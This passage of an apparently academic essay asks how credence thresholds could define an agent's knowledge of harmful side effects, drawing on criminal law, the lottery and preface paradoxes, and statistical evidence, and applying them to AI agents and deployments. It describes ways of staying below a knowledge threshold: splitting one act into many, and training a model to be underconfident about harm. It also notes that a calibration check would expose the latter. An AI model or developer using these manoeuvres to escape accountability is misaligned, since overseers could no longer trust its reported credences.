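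The success clause therefore seems better suited to intention than to knowledge. It covers harms that an agent is willing to cause to get what it wants, and that willingness may deserve as much blame as knowledge. But an agent asked whether a side effect will happen should report the unconditional probability, and anyone trying to establish what the agent expected should use that probability too.

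Used alone, the draft bill's wording also misses harms that occur only if the act fails. Suppose a burglar uses home-made explosives to open a safe. If they work, they will open the safe and leave the guard next door unhurt. The burglar thinks it 99.5 per cent likely that they will misfire, wreck the room without opening the safe, and kill the guard. The probability of death given success is 0, so the wording does not cover a death that the burglar is almost certain of causing. Ashton's definition does cover it, because a high plain probability is enough. The table shows how much the two probabilities can differ.

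| Case | Plain probability of harm | Success-conditional probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable bomb | 1 | 1 |
| Unreliable bomb | 0.015 | 1 |
| Rocket aimed at orbit | 0.000001 | 1 |
| Small rocket | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Burglar's explosives | 0.995 | 0 |
| Clean-up job | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The success-conditional probability also depends on how we describe D's aim. If the aim were "to collect the money without killing anyone", the probability of a death given success would be 0. Kleiman-Weiner's test partly guards against this because it depends on what would change D's plan. D would plant the bomb even if a payout without deaths were impossible, so avoiding deaths is something D would like but not part of D's aim.

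### High probability and raised probability

Neither part of Ashton's definition compares the action with what would have happened otherwise, so a side effect can satisfy the definition even if the action made no difference to it. Suppose D was sure that a hospital patient in another city would die that evening. The probability of that death, given that D plants the bomb, is close to 1, and on the formal definition D would obliquely intend it. Ashton notices a milder case, in which the bomber obliquely intends not to go shopping, and calls it slightly strange but unimportant. The prose definition in the companion paper excludes the patient's death by requiring that the agent's actions, with or without the intended outcome, *cause* the side effect.

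Causation doesn't remove every difficulty. The English lawyer J. C. Smith imagined a father who throws his child from a burning house, knowing that the fall will seriously injure the child but that the child will die if left in the fire. Ashton reports that Smith accepted the "if he were to succeed" wording but wanted a further rule that people do not obliquely intend a result they are acting to avoid.

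This case differs from the bomb because the throw lowers the probability of harm. Suppose the father thinks serious harm is 99 per cent likely if he throws the child and 100 per cent likely if he doesn't. Serious harm is very likely given the throw, but the throw lowers its probability by one percentage point and lowers the probability of death by much more. One response is to require that the action raise the probability of the harm, so that an agent knows a side effect *x* of an action *a* only if P(x | a) is high *and* exceeds P(x | b), where *b* is whatever the agent would otherwise have done.

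This requirement wouldn't reliably protect the father, because it depends on how we describe the harm. The throw lowers the probability of "serious harm" but raises the probability of "broken legs" from almost 0 to almost 1. Smith's rule has a similar weakness, because the father is acting to avoid the child's death but not to avoid broken legs.

The requirement would also excuse people who should not be excused. Suppose two bombers, each aware of the other, plant reliable bombs on the same aircraft, timed to explode together. The passengers would die even if one bomber stayed at home, so neither bomber raises the probability of the deaths. Under the requirement, neither would know that they were killing anyone.

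A comparison also needs a baseline, and there may be several. If an automatic purge tonight has a 90 per cent chance of deleting the colleague's files, running the clean-up job raises the probability of losing them only from 0.90 to 0.93, compared with doing nothing. But if the agent could have copied the folder to a backup first, with a 1 per cent chance of loss, the job raises the probability from 0.01 to 0.93 compared with that option. Joseph Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, whose definition of intention Ashton also extends, compare the action with a specified list of alternatives, called a *reference set*. Often the list contains only doing nothing, which is convenient, but for the clean-up agent it would leave out the backup, the alternative that matters most.

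It seems better to say that the father knows he will hurt the child and is right to do it. Knowing a side effect would then require near-certainty that the action will cause it, while the comparison with alternatives would help decide whether the action was justified. Ashton likewise excuses a surgeon who harms a patient in a life-saving operation through doctrines such as necessity, which are separate from any theory of intention. Smith's rule does have the advantage that the father would not need a defence at all.

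### When small risks add up

So far the agent has acted once. Suppose an act carries a 1-in-100,000 risk of harming someone, and an agent performs it many times. If the risks are independent, so that the result of one act tells us nothing about the others, the probability that *n* acts cause at least one harm is:

P(at least one harm) = 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^n

The expression in brackets is the probability that a single act is harmless. Raising it to the power *n* gives the probability that all *n* acts are harmless, and subtracting that from 1 gives the probability that at least one is harmful.

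| Number of acts | Expected number of harms | Probability of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | about 1% |
| 100,000 | 1 | about 63% |
| 300,000 | 3 | about 95% |
| 460,000 | 4.6 | about 99% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | about 99.995% |

The probability that a single act causes the side effect is far below any plausible threshold, but the probability that at least one of a million acts causes it exceeds even Jacob Bernoulli's threshold of 999/1000. Ashton raises this problem for automated systems while discussing recklessness, and concludes that no single level of acceptable risk suits every case. A tiny risk per action can become a large one over many actions, and the tolerable level of risk is lower for deaths than for broken windows.

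The figures depend heavily on the acts being independent. Suppose instead that there is a 1-in-100,000 chance that a design fault makes every act harmful, and that without the fault no act is harmful. The probability of at least one harm is then 1 in 100,000, however many acts there are. The expected number of harms from a million acts is still 10, but it now comes from a very small chance of a million harms.

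Uncertainty about the risk itself can also keep an agent below the threshold. Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that each act carries a 1-in-50,000 risk of harm and that the acts are completely safe. The average risk per act is still 1 in 100,000, but the agent's credence that a million acts will harm someone is only about 0.5, because there is an even chance that the acts are harmless. An agent can therefore be nearly certain that a long series of acts will cause harm only if it is nearly certain that the danger is real.

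### Statistical and individualized knowledge

*Individualized knowledge* is near-certainty that a particular act will harm a particular victim. Someone has it if they run over a pedestrian to get to a meeting on time, practically certain that the pedestrian will die. *Statistical knowledge* is near-certainty that an activity or series of acts will harm someone, without near-certainty about any one act or victim. A delivery company has it if it expects to kill about ten people over a million trips.

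Most people would judge the driver far more harshly, even though the company expects ten times as many deaths. Simons defends a distinction of this kind in *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012), arguing in outline that an actor does not become more culpable merely by multiplying exposures to a risk, and that a risk concentrated on one person or a few is especially hard to justify.

Suppose a delivery is worth 1 point and a death counts as a loss of 50,000. At a 1-in-100,000 risk of death per trip, the expected loss is 0.5 points, so each trip has a net value of 0.5 and a million trips have a net value of 500,000. The benefits and risks grow in proportion, so if one trip is justified, it is hard to see why the millionth should turn the whole series into something like murder. The same reasoning applies if a million self-employed drivers make one trip each. None of them has reason to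 expect a death, and it would be strange if a company became a knowing killer by taking over all their vans and changing nothing else.

The best objection is that an organisation working on a large scale can take precautions that a single driver can't. Suppose a redesigned braking system would cost 200,000 points to develop, cost nothing to install and prevent all the deaths. No one would develop it for a single trip, where it would save 0.5 points. Over a million trips it would save 500,000, so a company that refused to develop it would be unjustified. The company is also likely to have accident records that individual drivers lack. Defenders of the distinction can accept all this, because it shows that the company is culpable for neglecting a worthwhile precaution. The number of trips matters because it makes the precaution worthwhile, and it would matter in the same way if the probability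 of a death were 60 per cent instead of 99.995.

A deeper objection is that an argument about justification cannot settle what the company knows. If its managers are 99.995 per cent sure that the year's deliveries will kill someone, it is natural to say that they know it, however useful the deliveries are. The better way to defend the distinction is to specify exactly what they know. They know that the year's deliveries will cause a death, but they don't know of any particular trip that it will cause one. A law against knowingly killing someone by an act is most naturally read as requiring that knowledge about the particular act.

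The claim about concentrated risk is based on what each potential victim could accept. A person might reasonably agree to a 1-in-100,000 risk in exchange for living in a town with deliveries, especially if everyone shares the benefits and the risk, but hardly anyone would agree to a near-certainty of being run over so that a stranger could be on time. This is a good reason to judge the driver more severely, even when the expected number of deaths is the same.

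Concentration of risk doesn't explain who counts as knowing. To hide a mistake at a bottling plant, a worker slips one contaminated bottle into the supply for a city of a million people, sure that whoever drinks it will die. If everyone is equally likely to get the bottle, each person's risk is one in a million, lower than the risk from a single delivery trip. The risk is not concentrated at all, but the worker plainly knows that slipping the bottle into the supply will kill someone. Because the worker is nearly certain that this particular act will cause a death but has no idea whose, the case fits neither individualized nor statistical knowledge as defined above.

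Near-certainty about the result of a single decision seems sufficient for knowledge, whether or not the risk is spread widely and whether or not the decision is a good one. The worker's act has no justification, but the same seems true of justified acts. Suppose a health service sends out a million doses of a vaccine in a single order and expects them to save thousands of lives. Each dose carries an independent 1-in-100,000 risk of a fatal reaction, so the service is 99.995 per cent sure that the order will cause at least one death. It seems right to say that the service knows this, and also that it should send the vaccine.

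### One model, many copies

An AI model may answer millions of questions through copies that run at the same time. Suppose a model gives advice about medicine doses, and each answer independently has a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a serious injury. Whether anyone knows that an injury will follow depends on whether we consider a single answer or many answers together.

- For a single answer, the probability is 0.001 per cent.
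- For a user who asks 1,000 questions, it is about 1 per cent.
- For a deployment that gives a million answers, it is about 99.995 per cent.
- For a policy, meaning the rule by which the model turns questions into answers, the probability depends on how often the model will apply it.

Even if we assume that the aim succeeds, the probability of injury still depends on whether the aim covers one act or many. It will be small if the aim is to help one user with one question, but an injury is practically certain if the aim is to answer a million questions, because success then includes giving a million answers.

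The average risk of injury can be low even when the model knows that an injury will follow in a particular conversation. Suppose that all the injuries come from one recognisable situation, in which the user mentions a kidney disease that makes the usual dose dangerous. Such users ask one question in 100,000, and the model recommends the usual dose to them anyway. The average risk is still 1 in 100,000. But if the model has processed what the user wrote and understands the danger, its credence in an injury in that conversation may be 0.99 or more. The model would then have individualized knowledge, without any need to add up small risks.

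The same difference matters in an example from the legal scholar John Child, which Ashton retells. Two hunters agree that one of them will shoot whatever comes out of the bushes. If he kills a person without being sure what he is shooting at, the killing is reckless. If they agree that he should shoot even when he recognises a person, he commits murder by doing so, and the other hunter is guilty of conspiracy to murder. The distinction depends on what the hunter will be aware of when he fires, not on how often people come out of the bushes.

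Ashton uses this example to define *ulterior intent*, an intention about future conduct. An agent has it if there is a foreseeable situation in which it would intend the harm, directly or obliquely, and it is already committed to acting that way if the situation arises. A model that no longer learns after its release comes close to such a commitment, because its policy is fixed. Ashton notes the troubling implication that, under the English law of attempts, a system whose fixed policy included a crime in some rare situation would already be committing an offence when someone switched it on. For the dosage model, the definition would cover the policy of ignoring kidney disease, but not a policy whose injuries were scattered unpredictably among ordinary answers, because the model would not be nearly certain of causing an injury in any situation.

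The decision seems to be the most defensible unit for assessing the probability. A decision here is whatever an agent settles at one time, on the information it has, without a later chance to reconsider. The model's decision is normally a single answer, while the developer's is the release, which resembles the health service's order of vaccine. The developer can therefore know that a release will injure someone even though no copy of the model knows that its own answer will. The developer's decision then has to be judged by its benefits and by whether a reasonable precaution would have prevented the injuries, unless lawmakers prefer to replace questions about knowledge with fixed duties.

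A copy of the model might infer that a million copies are giving similar answers and that some user will be hurt. That belief is about the copies' combined effect, and the copy's own answer still has only a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing an injury. Treating each answer as the unit works less well when a model advises the same person day after day, because each recommendation may build on the last. The recommended doses might each be safe alone but dangerous together, so the risks would not be independent and it would be better to assess the course of advice as a whole.

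### Splitting and merging acts

If a threshold applies to single acts, an agent can stay below it by dividing one act into many. Suppose a folder contains 1,000 files, and the clean-up agent thinks each has an independent 0.5 per cent chance of still being needed by a colleague. One command that empties the folder has a probability of 1 − 0.995^1000, or about 99.3 per cent, of deleting at least one needed file. With a threshold of 0.99, the agent knows that it will do so. If it instead deletes the files with 1,000 separate commands, the probability for each command is only 0.5 per cent, so none reaches the threshold, although the same files are lost.

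Treating the decision as the unit blocks this manoeuvre. In Ashton's definitions, an "action" can already be a sequence of actions, and a plan is a sequence that is predictable before the first step. An agent that decides to work through the whole folder has made one decision, however many commands that takes. If the agent instead checked with the colleague after each deletion and stopped when it found that a file was needed, each deletion would follow a new decision based on new information.

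Merging acts can raise the probability of a harm above the threshold, just as splitting them can keep it below. If we merged several lifetimes of careful driving, an injury could be practically certain, but nobody decides on all those journeys at once. Harms can be merged as well as acts. Suppose a man throws a baby against a wall, believing that there is a 60 per cent chance that it will die and a 39.5 per cent chance that it will survive with serious injuries. Neither result is virtually certain by itself, but "death or serious injury" has a probability of 99.5 per cent. The *Woollin* direction merges the two, whereas he would not meet a test that required virtual certainty of death.

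Staged releases are a harder case. Suppose a developer releases the dosage model in ten batches of 100,000 answers. Each batch has about a 63 per cent chance of injuring someone, so no single batch is practically certain to do so, but the ten together almost certainly will. If the developer studies the injury reports after each batch and is prepared to withdraw the model, it makes ten decisions, and the later ones rest on better evidence than the first. A developer that has committed itself to all ten batches whatever the reports show makes only one decision, and the relevant probability is 99.995 per cent.

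## Whether a fixed credence threshold can define knowledge

Philosophers already have a simple rule for turning credences into beliefs. The *Lockean thesis*, named after John Locke, holds that a rational agent believes a claim exactly when its credence in that claim reaches some threshold *t*:

agent believes p if and only if Cr(p) ≥ t

According to the simplest definition, an agent knows that its action will cause a side effect if, when it decides, its credence that the action will do so is at least a fixed threshold, say 0.99. The threshold is the same for every harm, and anyone who can find out the agent's credence can apply the definition. Knowledge normally requires truth as well as belief, but the definition has difficulties even if we set that requirement aside.

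### Lotteries and prefaces

Suppose a faulty job deletes all but one of the 200 files in a folder and picks the survivor at random. The agent's credence that any given file will be deleted is 0.995, so by the simple definition it knows of each file that the job will delete it. It is also certain that one file will survive, and these claims can't all be true. This is the *lottery paradox*, which Henry Kyburg introduced in 1961 using lottery tickets. Raising the threshold doesn't remove the paradox, because a larger lottery brings it back. Lara Buchak states the general condition in *Belief, Credence, and Norms* (2014). For a threshold t, the paradox arises in any fair lottery with more than 1/(1 − t) tickets, which is more than 100 tickets for a threshold of 0.99 and more than 1,000 for 0.999.

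The *preface paradox* needs no lottery. An author stands by every sentence in a book but admits in the preface that some of them are probably wrong. Similarly, suppose an action has 100 possible side effects, independent of one another, and the agent has a credence of 0.99 in each. It knows that each will occur, but its credence that they all will is only

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

With 459 such side effects, the agent's credence that they will all occur is just below 0.01. The agent then knows that each one will occur and also knows that at least one won't.

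Both paradoxes assume that an agent that believes several claims should also believe their conjunction. Defenders of the Lockean thesis reject this assumption, because small doubts about each claim can add up to a large doubt about the conjunction. Rejecting it is reasonable for credences but harder to accept for knowledge, since we would normally say that someone who knows each of two things knows both. Other philosophers have tried to keep the threshold and add exceptions for lottery-like cases. Buchak cites a 2006 result by Igor Douven and Timothy Williamson, who showed that exceptions defined in purely formal terms face modified versions of the same paradox.

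### Testing one element at a time

A criminal court rarely has to combine an agent's beliefs in this way. The Model Penal Code applies its mental states to each material element of an offence separately. If a prosecutor brought a separate charge for each file that the faulty job deleted, the court would consider one credence of 0.995 at a time and find knowledge on all 199 charges. There would be no charge of destroying the surviving file, so the verdicts would be consistent.

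A threshold can be misapplied when the offence itself covers several results. Suppose a statute creates a more serious offence of knowingly destroying a whole collection of 100 files, and an agent has an independent credence of 0.99 in the loss of each. If a court reasoned that the agent knew all the files would be lost because it knew each one would be, it would convict on a credence of 0.37. The court should instead compare the threshold with the agent's credence in exactly what the offence requires. This agent knows that at least 96 files will be lost, with a credence of about 0.997, but not that at least 97 will be, since its credence in that is about 0.98.

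Whether an agent meets the threshold also depends on how a statute divides an offence into elements. An agent with independent credences of 0.99 in three elements meets the threshold for each, although its credence that all three hold is about 0.97. If the legislature had written them as a single element, the agent would not have met it. This flaw is modest, and statutes rarely have enough elements to make it much worse. The paradoxes are therefore a minor problem for a threshold that courts use only to classify an agent's state of mind, though they would be more serious for an agent that treated everything above 0.99 as established and kept drawing conclusions from it.

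### Stable credences

Hannes Leitgeb's *stability theory* of belief tries to keep a high threshold while allowing an agent to combine its beliefs. Leitgeb calls a claim X stable if the agent's credence in it would stay above one half whatever the agent learned, provided that the new information was compatible with X:

Cr(X | Y) > 1/2 for every Y that is compatible with X and has a credence above 0

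The agent's beliefs consist of some stable claim and everything that follows from it, so they never contradict one another. If there are finitely many possibilities, X is stable when each possibility in which X is true is more probable than all the possibilities in which X is false put together. (A claim with credence 1 is always stable.)

Requiring stability deals with the faulty job that spares one of 200 files. Suppose the agent learns that the survivor is either file 1 or file 2. Its credence that file 1 will be deleted falls from 0.995 to exactly 0.5, so the claim isn't stable and the agent needn't believe it. The same argument applies to every other file.

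The clean-up agent shows a weakness in the theory, which is that stability depends on how finely the possibilities are divided. Suppose the agent distinguishes three possibilities: the job deletes the colleague's files (0.93), the colleague has already moved them (0.06), or a permission setting protects them (0.01). Deletion is stable, because 0.93 is more than the 0.07 total for the other two. But the agent reached 0.93 by counting 100 equally likely possibilities, in 93 of which the files were deleted. Each of those 93 has a probability of only 0.01, which is less than 0.07, so deletion isn't stable on this finer division. If the agent learned that either a particular one of the 93 was true or the files would survive, its credence in deletion would drop to 0.01 / 0.08, or 0.125.

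Leitgeb accepts that belief depends on how an agent divides up the possibilities. This is hard to accept in a legal test, because a defendant could escape knowledge by describing the same situation in more detail. The finest descriptions also set a very demanding standard for belief. If an agent assigns 0.99 to each of 100 independent side effects and distinguishes every combination, its only nontrivial stable belief is that at least one of them will occur. It would not know that any particular side effect would occur.

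### A range of credences

Evidence doesn't always support a single probability, so some philosophers represent an agent's state of mind by a set of probabilities. The lowest of these is the *lower bound*. Under a more cautious definition, the agent would know a side effect only if the lower bound were at least 0.99.

Suppose two agents each consult three forecasting programs, which they trust equally, about whether a job will delete some files.

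| | Forecasts | Average | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with disagreeing forecasts | 0.975, 0.998, 0.999 | 0.991 | 0.975 |
| Agent with agreeing forecasts | 0.990, 0.991, 0.991 | 0.991 | 0.990 |

By the simple definition, both agents know that the files will be lost, since each has an average credence of about 0.991. By the lower-bound definition, only the agent with agreeing forecasts knows. The lower bound seems to capture something that a single credence leaves out. John Maynard Keynes distinguished the probability that evidence gives a claim from the *weight* of the evidence, which is roughly the amount of it. *The Reasonable and the Relevant* applies this idea to legal standards of proof and explains that new evidence can lower a probability but always adds weight. More evidence often narrows the range too, but not always.

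However, the lower bound makes knowledge too easy to avoid. If the agent with agreeing forecasts kept a fourth, badly designed program that always gave 0.5, its lower bound would fall to 0.5 and it would no longer know. An agent that never dismissed a far-fetched forecast would know almost nothing. The definition therefore needs a rule about which forecasts to take seriously, and that rule would largely determine what the agent knows. The definition also does not resolve the lottery paradox, because in a fair lottery the evidence supports one exact probability and the range has no width.

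### Being sure that the chance is high

The Code's phrase "aware that it is practically certain" can be read as having two layers. The inner layer is a claim about the world, that the harm has a very high chance of happening. The outer layer is the agent's attitude to that claim. If ch(x) is the chance of the side effect, the nested definition is

Cr(ch(x) ≥ c) ≥ t

so it needs two numbers, one for how high the chance must be and one for how sure the agent must be of it.

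Two agents with the same overall credence can differ on this test. Suppose one agent knows that its job will consult a random device that spares the folder one time in ten, so it is sure that the chance of deletion is 0.9. A second agent's job uses no random device, but the agent has a credence of 0.1 that a permission setting makes deletion impossible and 0.9 that deletion is inevitable. Both agents have an overall credence of 0.9 in deletion, and an expected-value calculation would treat them alike. But the first agent is sure that deletion is not practically certain, while the second has a credence of 0.9 that it is. If c is 0.99, only the second agent knows when t is 0.9, and neither knows when t is 0.99.

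The two cases differ in a similar way under the *Woollin* direction. With the random device, deletion is not virtually certain in fact, so the factual part of the direction is not met. With the permission setting, the factual part is met if the folder turns out to be unprotected, and the remaining question is whether a credence of 0.9 amounts to appreciating that deletion is virtually certain. The agent with the permission setting also has a reason to check the folder's settings before acting, because that would remove all its doubt, while the agent with the random device could not remove its doubt by checking anything beforehand.

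The nested definition and the simple one differ only slightly at very high credences. An agent's overall credence in a harm should equal the average of the chances it considers possible, weighted by its credence in each. If c and t are both 0.99, an agent could meet the nested definition with an overall credence as low as 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98. It could also fail with an overall credence of 0.99, for instance if it thought the chance equally likely to be 0.985 or 0.995. But any agent with an overall credence of at least 0.9999 meets the nested definition.

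A harder problem is what "chance" means. In *Knowledge, Risk, and Wrongdoing*, Johnson (2011) describes a Pennsylvania case in which Malone put one bullet in a five-chamber revolver, pointed it at a friend and pulled the trigger three times. The gun fired on the third pull, and the court put the probability of its firing at 60 per cent or more. But the bullet was in the third chamber all along, so given all the facts, the first two pulls had no chance of killing and the third was certain to. Johnson argues that in an effectively deterministic world, every result has a probability of 0 or 1 once all the facts are included.

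If chances depend on all the facts, "the chance is high" means "it will happen", and the nested definition becomes the same as the simple one. If they depend only on what the agent knows, the nested definition can't distinguish the agent with the random device from the agent with the permission setting, because each agent's evidence gives a probability of 0.9. It separates them only if chances depend on something in between, such as how the job and the folder are set up. Buchak describes objective chance in roughly this way, as relative to a fixed background such as the bias of a coin or the number of tickets in a lottery. A court using the nested definition would have to specify that background in each case.

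### Buchak on belief and blame

All these definitions, however elaborate, start from an agent's probabilities. Buchak argues that no definition of this kind can capture rational belief, and that blame depends on belief. If so, a test of knowledge meant to guide blame may need more than credences.

The argument begins with two cases. In the first, a blue bus hits a car at night, and 80 per cent of the city's blue buses belong to the Blue Bus Company. With no other evidence, a rational observer has a credence of 0.8 that one of the company's buses was responsible. In the second, the bus is green, and two companies operate equal numbers of green buses. A witness who is wrong a quarter of the time identifies the bus as the Green Bus Company's, so the rational credence is 0.75. Buchak thinks we ought to believe that the Green Bus Company's bus was responsible in the second case, but not that the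 Blue Bus Company's was in the first, although the credence is higher in the first. If 0.75 seems too low for belief, the figures can be changed to, say, 95 per cent of the buses and a witness who is right 90 per cent of the time.

This rules out a fixed threshold. It also rules out a threshold that rises with the stakes, because the stakes are the same in both cases.

Buchak then argues that no other purely formal feature of the credences will work either. Suppose someone stole your phone when only Jake and Barbara were in the room. Learning that Jake looks guilty might raise your credence in his guilt by exactly as much as learning that men are much more likely to steal phones. Only the guilty look seems to justify believing that he did it. A plausible explanation is that stealing the phone would cause Jake to look guilty but would not cause him to be a man. Probabilities alone do not generally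 distinguish causation from correlation.

Something like Leitgeb's stability could detect credences based on statistics if they were more fragile than others. Buchak tests whether they are by adding a new witness to each case, right 75 per cent of the time, who blames the other company. The credence about the Blue Bus Company, which is based on statistics, falls from 0.8 to 0.57, and the one about the Green Bus Company falls from 0.75 to 0.5. The statistical credence holds up at least as well.

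The last part of the argument is Buchak's *blame norm*, according to which you should blame someone if and only if you believe (or know) that they did wrong, and in proportion to how serious the wrong was, not to your credence. If you are 99 per cent sure, and believe, that someone stole a chocolate bar, you feel slightly indignant. If you have a credence of only 0.2 that someone stole from a hungry orphan, you don't blame them at all, even if credence multiplied by seriousness is higher for the second theft.

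A defender of credences could say instead that we should blame people when doing so has higher expected moral value than not doing so, and assign a large negative value to blaming on statistics alone. Buchak replies that a high enough credence would outweigh any finite negative value. Yet it would be wrong to blame a particular person for theft just because 99.9 per cent of people in some group they belong to are thieves. *Statistical Resentment* also treats resentment based only on statistics as suspect, and notes that resentment is more than a belief, so practical as well as epistemic norms may apply to it.

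People can resist the argument by giving up the intuitions behind it. *Statistical Evidence* (2022) argues that statistical evidence alone should be enough even for a criminal conviction. Ross (2021), in *Justice in epistemic gaps*, defends a narrower exception for civil cases. If any of several companies could have harmed someone and nothing shows which one did, refusing to rely on statistics can be a serious injustice to the victim.

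Even if Buchak is right, the argument concerns the person who blames. A juror may need to believe outright that an agent knew what it would cause, but it doesn't follow that the agent must have believed outright that the harm would happen. The juror could firmly believe, perhaps from the agent's records, that the agent had a credence of 0.997 that the files would be lost, and blame it for going ahead. Buchak's argument applies to the agent's own state of mind only with the further premise that this degree of blame is reserved for those who believe outright that the harm will follow.

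### Knowing from bare statistics

That further premise would matter most where an agent's near-certainty comes only from statistics. Suppose a plant manager wants to clear a blocked pipe that empties into a stream where a camper is drinking. The manager picks one of 200 identical-looking drums at random and pours its contents in. Any of them would clear the pipe, but 199 contain a deadly poison and one is harmless. The manager's credence that the camper will die is 0.995. If statistics alone can't produce knowledge, the manager doesn't know that the camper will die.

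There are good reasons to think that a fixed credence threshold often can't define knowledge. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) compares two people with losing lottery tickets. The first hasn't seen the result and has a one-in-a-million chance of having won. The second started with better odds, perhaps one in a thousand, but has read the winning numbers in a newspaper. After allowing for misprints, the second person's chance of having won is also one in a million. Most people would say that only the newspaper reader knows their ticket lost.

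Enoch and colleagues explain the difference through *sensitivity*. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. If the newspaper reader's ticket had won, the paper would probably have printed its number, and the reader would not have believed that the ticket lost. The other person would have been just as pessimistic with a winning ticket. Enoch and colleagues claim only that sensitivity makes a belief better, other things being equal, and do not insist that all knowledge requires it.

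This caution is wise, because beliefs about future side effects often fail the sensitivity test. Suppose D plants a carefully tested bomb on an aircraft. If a hidden flaw in the detonator were going to save the passengers, D would still expect them to die. D's belief is therefore insensitive, yet this is the standard example of knowing that a side effect will follow. Martin Smith's related idea of *normic support* handles the case better. Evidence gives normic support to a claim if the claim's being false despite that evidence would call for an explanation. If D's bomb fails, there must be an explanation, such as a broken wire, but the plant manager could pick the harmless drum by luck alone. On this account D's evidence supports knowledge and the manager's doesn't.

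Judith Jarvis Thomson's account also separates these cases, because it requires evidence to have a suitable causal connection with the fact. Gardiner, in *Legal Burdens of Proof and Statistical Evidence*, explains that the evidence may be an effect of the crime, such as fingerprints, or a cause of it, such as a gambling debt that leads to theft. A working bomb is evidence of the second kind. Gardiner points out that statistics can be causally connected too. Someone may gatecrash a concert *because* so many others are doing it, but the proportion of gatecrashers still seems too weak a basis for convicting them.

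Sarah Moss argues that credences can themselves be knowledge, so you can know that something is 99 per cent likely even if you don't know that it will happen. Moss also holds that legal proof requires knowledge of guilt. Statistics fall short, on this account, because we often have a moral duty, which Moss calls the *rule of consideration*, to keep in mind that a person may be an exception to a generalisation. Smartt (2020), in *Reconsidering the rule of consideration*, argues for rejecting this account of proof and shows that it depends crucially on that rule. The rule protects people from assumptions about what they have done, so it gives the plant manager no reason to say that the camper might escape poisoning.

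The law should not excuse the manager from a charge of knowing killing just because the remaining doubt came from a lottery, since the victim is in as much danger as if the doubt came from a possible fault in a tested bomb. Enoch and colleagues' own view of the law supports this conclusion. They deny that courts should value knowledge for its own sake, and for their children they would choose a legal system that convicts fewer innocent people over one whose verdicts rest on knowledge.

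In their view, courts should be wary of statistics because of incentives. Suppose 1,000 people attend an event and only ten bought tickets. If courts convicted people on that figure alone, John would face the same prospect of punishment whether or not he bought a ticket, so the law would give him no reason to buy one. The manager, by contrast, can avoid punishment by leaving the drum alone, if other evidence shows who poured it. Excusing people whose certainty is statistical would weaken the deterrent.

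The wording of the Model Penal Code suggests a solution. It requires awareness that the result is *practically certain*, which is a claim about probability. As Buchak observes, statistical evidence generally justifies outright belief in such a claim, even when it doesn't justify belief in the event itself. A ticket holder may not know that the ticket lost but can know that it had a 99 per cent chance of losing. Similarly, the plant manager knows that the camper's death is practically certain, as the Code requires. On this reading, the threshold determines which chances count as practically certain, and awareness is an outright attitude to the claim that the chance is that high. The definition still includes a number, but knowledge of the harm is not simply a high credence that it will occur.

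### Whether a trained model has only statistics

A language model learns from patterns in text, so all its evidence may be statistical. If so, and if statistical evidence alone can't support knowledge of events, the model would never know what its actions would cause, however high its credence.

A similar objection applies to people. Enoch and colleagues note that there is something statistical about a witness who is right 70 per cent of the time. Buchak responds to the suggestion that all evidence is statistical under some description. She argues that if blame depends on belief, some descriptions of the evidence must be privileged, because otherwise whether it was right to blame someone would depend on how we described the case. Defenders of the distinction are committed to this, but it doesn't settle how to describe a model's evidence.

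How a model learned to interpret evidence is a separate matter from the evidence it has in a particular case. Suppose the clean-up agent has never looked in the colleague's folder, but 99 per cent of folders with similar names contain files that someone still needs. Its evidence about this folder is statistical. Now suppose it lists the contents and finds a report the colleague edited that morning. The listing includes the report because the report is in the folder, and without it the listing would almost certainly have been different. The agent learned to read listings from many examples, but that doesn't make this evidence statistical, since a human witness also learned to recognise a bus from experience.

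A trained model can have both kinds of evidence, and a recorded credence of 0.99 may rest on either. Anyone who thinks the difference matters therefore has to find out what evidence the model relied on. But reliable statistics may be enough for knowing that a result is practically certain.

### Confident and wrong

The definitions so far require only that the agent's credence be high. In ordinary usage, knowledge also requires truth and usually some justification. Johnson argues that the drafters of the Model Penal Code took the difference between knowledge and belief seriously. The Code's definitions of recklessness and negligence refer to the circumstances "known to" the person, while its definition of attempt refers to the circumstances "as he believes them to be". Since a belief must be at least true and justified to count as knowledge, Johnson concludes that mistaken beliefs should play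 no part in measuring how risky someone's conduct was. The jury should work out the probability of harm from the facts the person knew, and the person's own estimate isn't decisive.

Johnson compares this with the law on police searches. Drug dealers use patchouli oil to hide the smell of marijuana, but an officer who smells the oil in a car can't use it to justify a search without knowing that they do. The probability therefore depends on what the officer knows, but not on how suspicious the officer feels.

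Johnson's argument concerns recklessness and negligence, and the Code's clause about practical certainty has no phrase about known circumstances. But a similar reading of the clause is natural if, as the word "aware" suggests, the certainty has to be real. The table applies this reading, with a threshold of 0.99, to three agents that run the clean-up job. In each case the job deletes the colleague's files.

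| Agent's credence in deletion | Probability supported by the facts it knew | Credence alone | With truth and justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.997 | 0.997 | knows | knows |
| 0.997 | 0.70 | knows | does not know |
| 0.70 | 0.997 | does not know | does not know |

The overconfident agent, in the middle row, is the hardest to classify. It was right that the files would be deleted, but the facts it knew made this only fairly likely. It therefore meets a truth condition that requires the deletion to happen, but not one that requires the deletion to have been practically certain, if certainty depends on the facts the agent knew. Certainty can't depend on all the facts instead, because Johnson's point about Malone's revolver would then apply and every harm that occurred would count as having been certain.

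A problem with requiring justification is that it makes bad reasoning a partial defence. The overconfident agent was as willing to destroy the files as the agent in the top row, and was just as sure of the result when it went ahead. If we want to judge what the agent was prepared to do, its credence matters more than the quality of its evidence. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's category of "intent", which requires only the belief that a result is practically certain, fits this agent well.

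It also fits an agent that had a credence of 0.997 that it was deleting someone's work, even though the folder was empty. An evaluator could still assess that agent for attempting to delete the work, or treat its choice as evidence of how it will act next time.

The underconfident agent in the bottom row gave the files a 30 per cent chance of surviving, although the facts it knew made their loss practically certain. Neither definition counts it as knowing, since it wasn't aware of what its evidence showed. It may still be reckless, because it recognised a 70 per cent risk and took it. If its credence in the loss had been 0.003 instead of 0.70, negligence would be the better description. A developer could keep a model below the knowledge threshold by training it to be less confident about harm, without making it any less harmful. A calibration check would expose this, because harms the model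 rated at 0.003 would occur much more often than that.

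## Treating a side effect as settled when deciding

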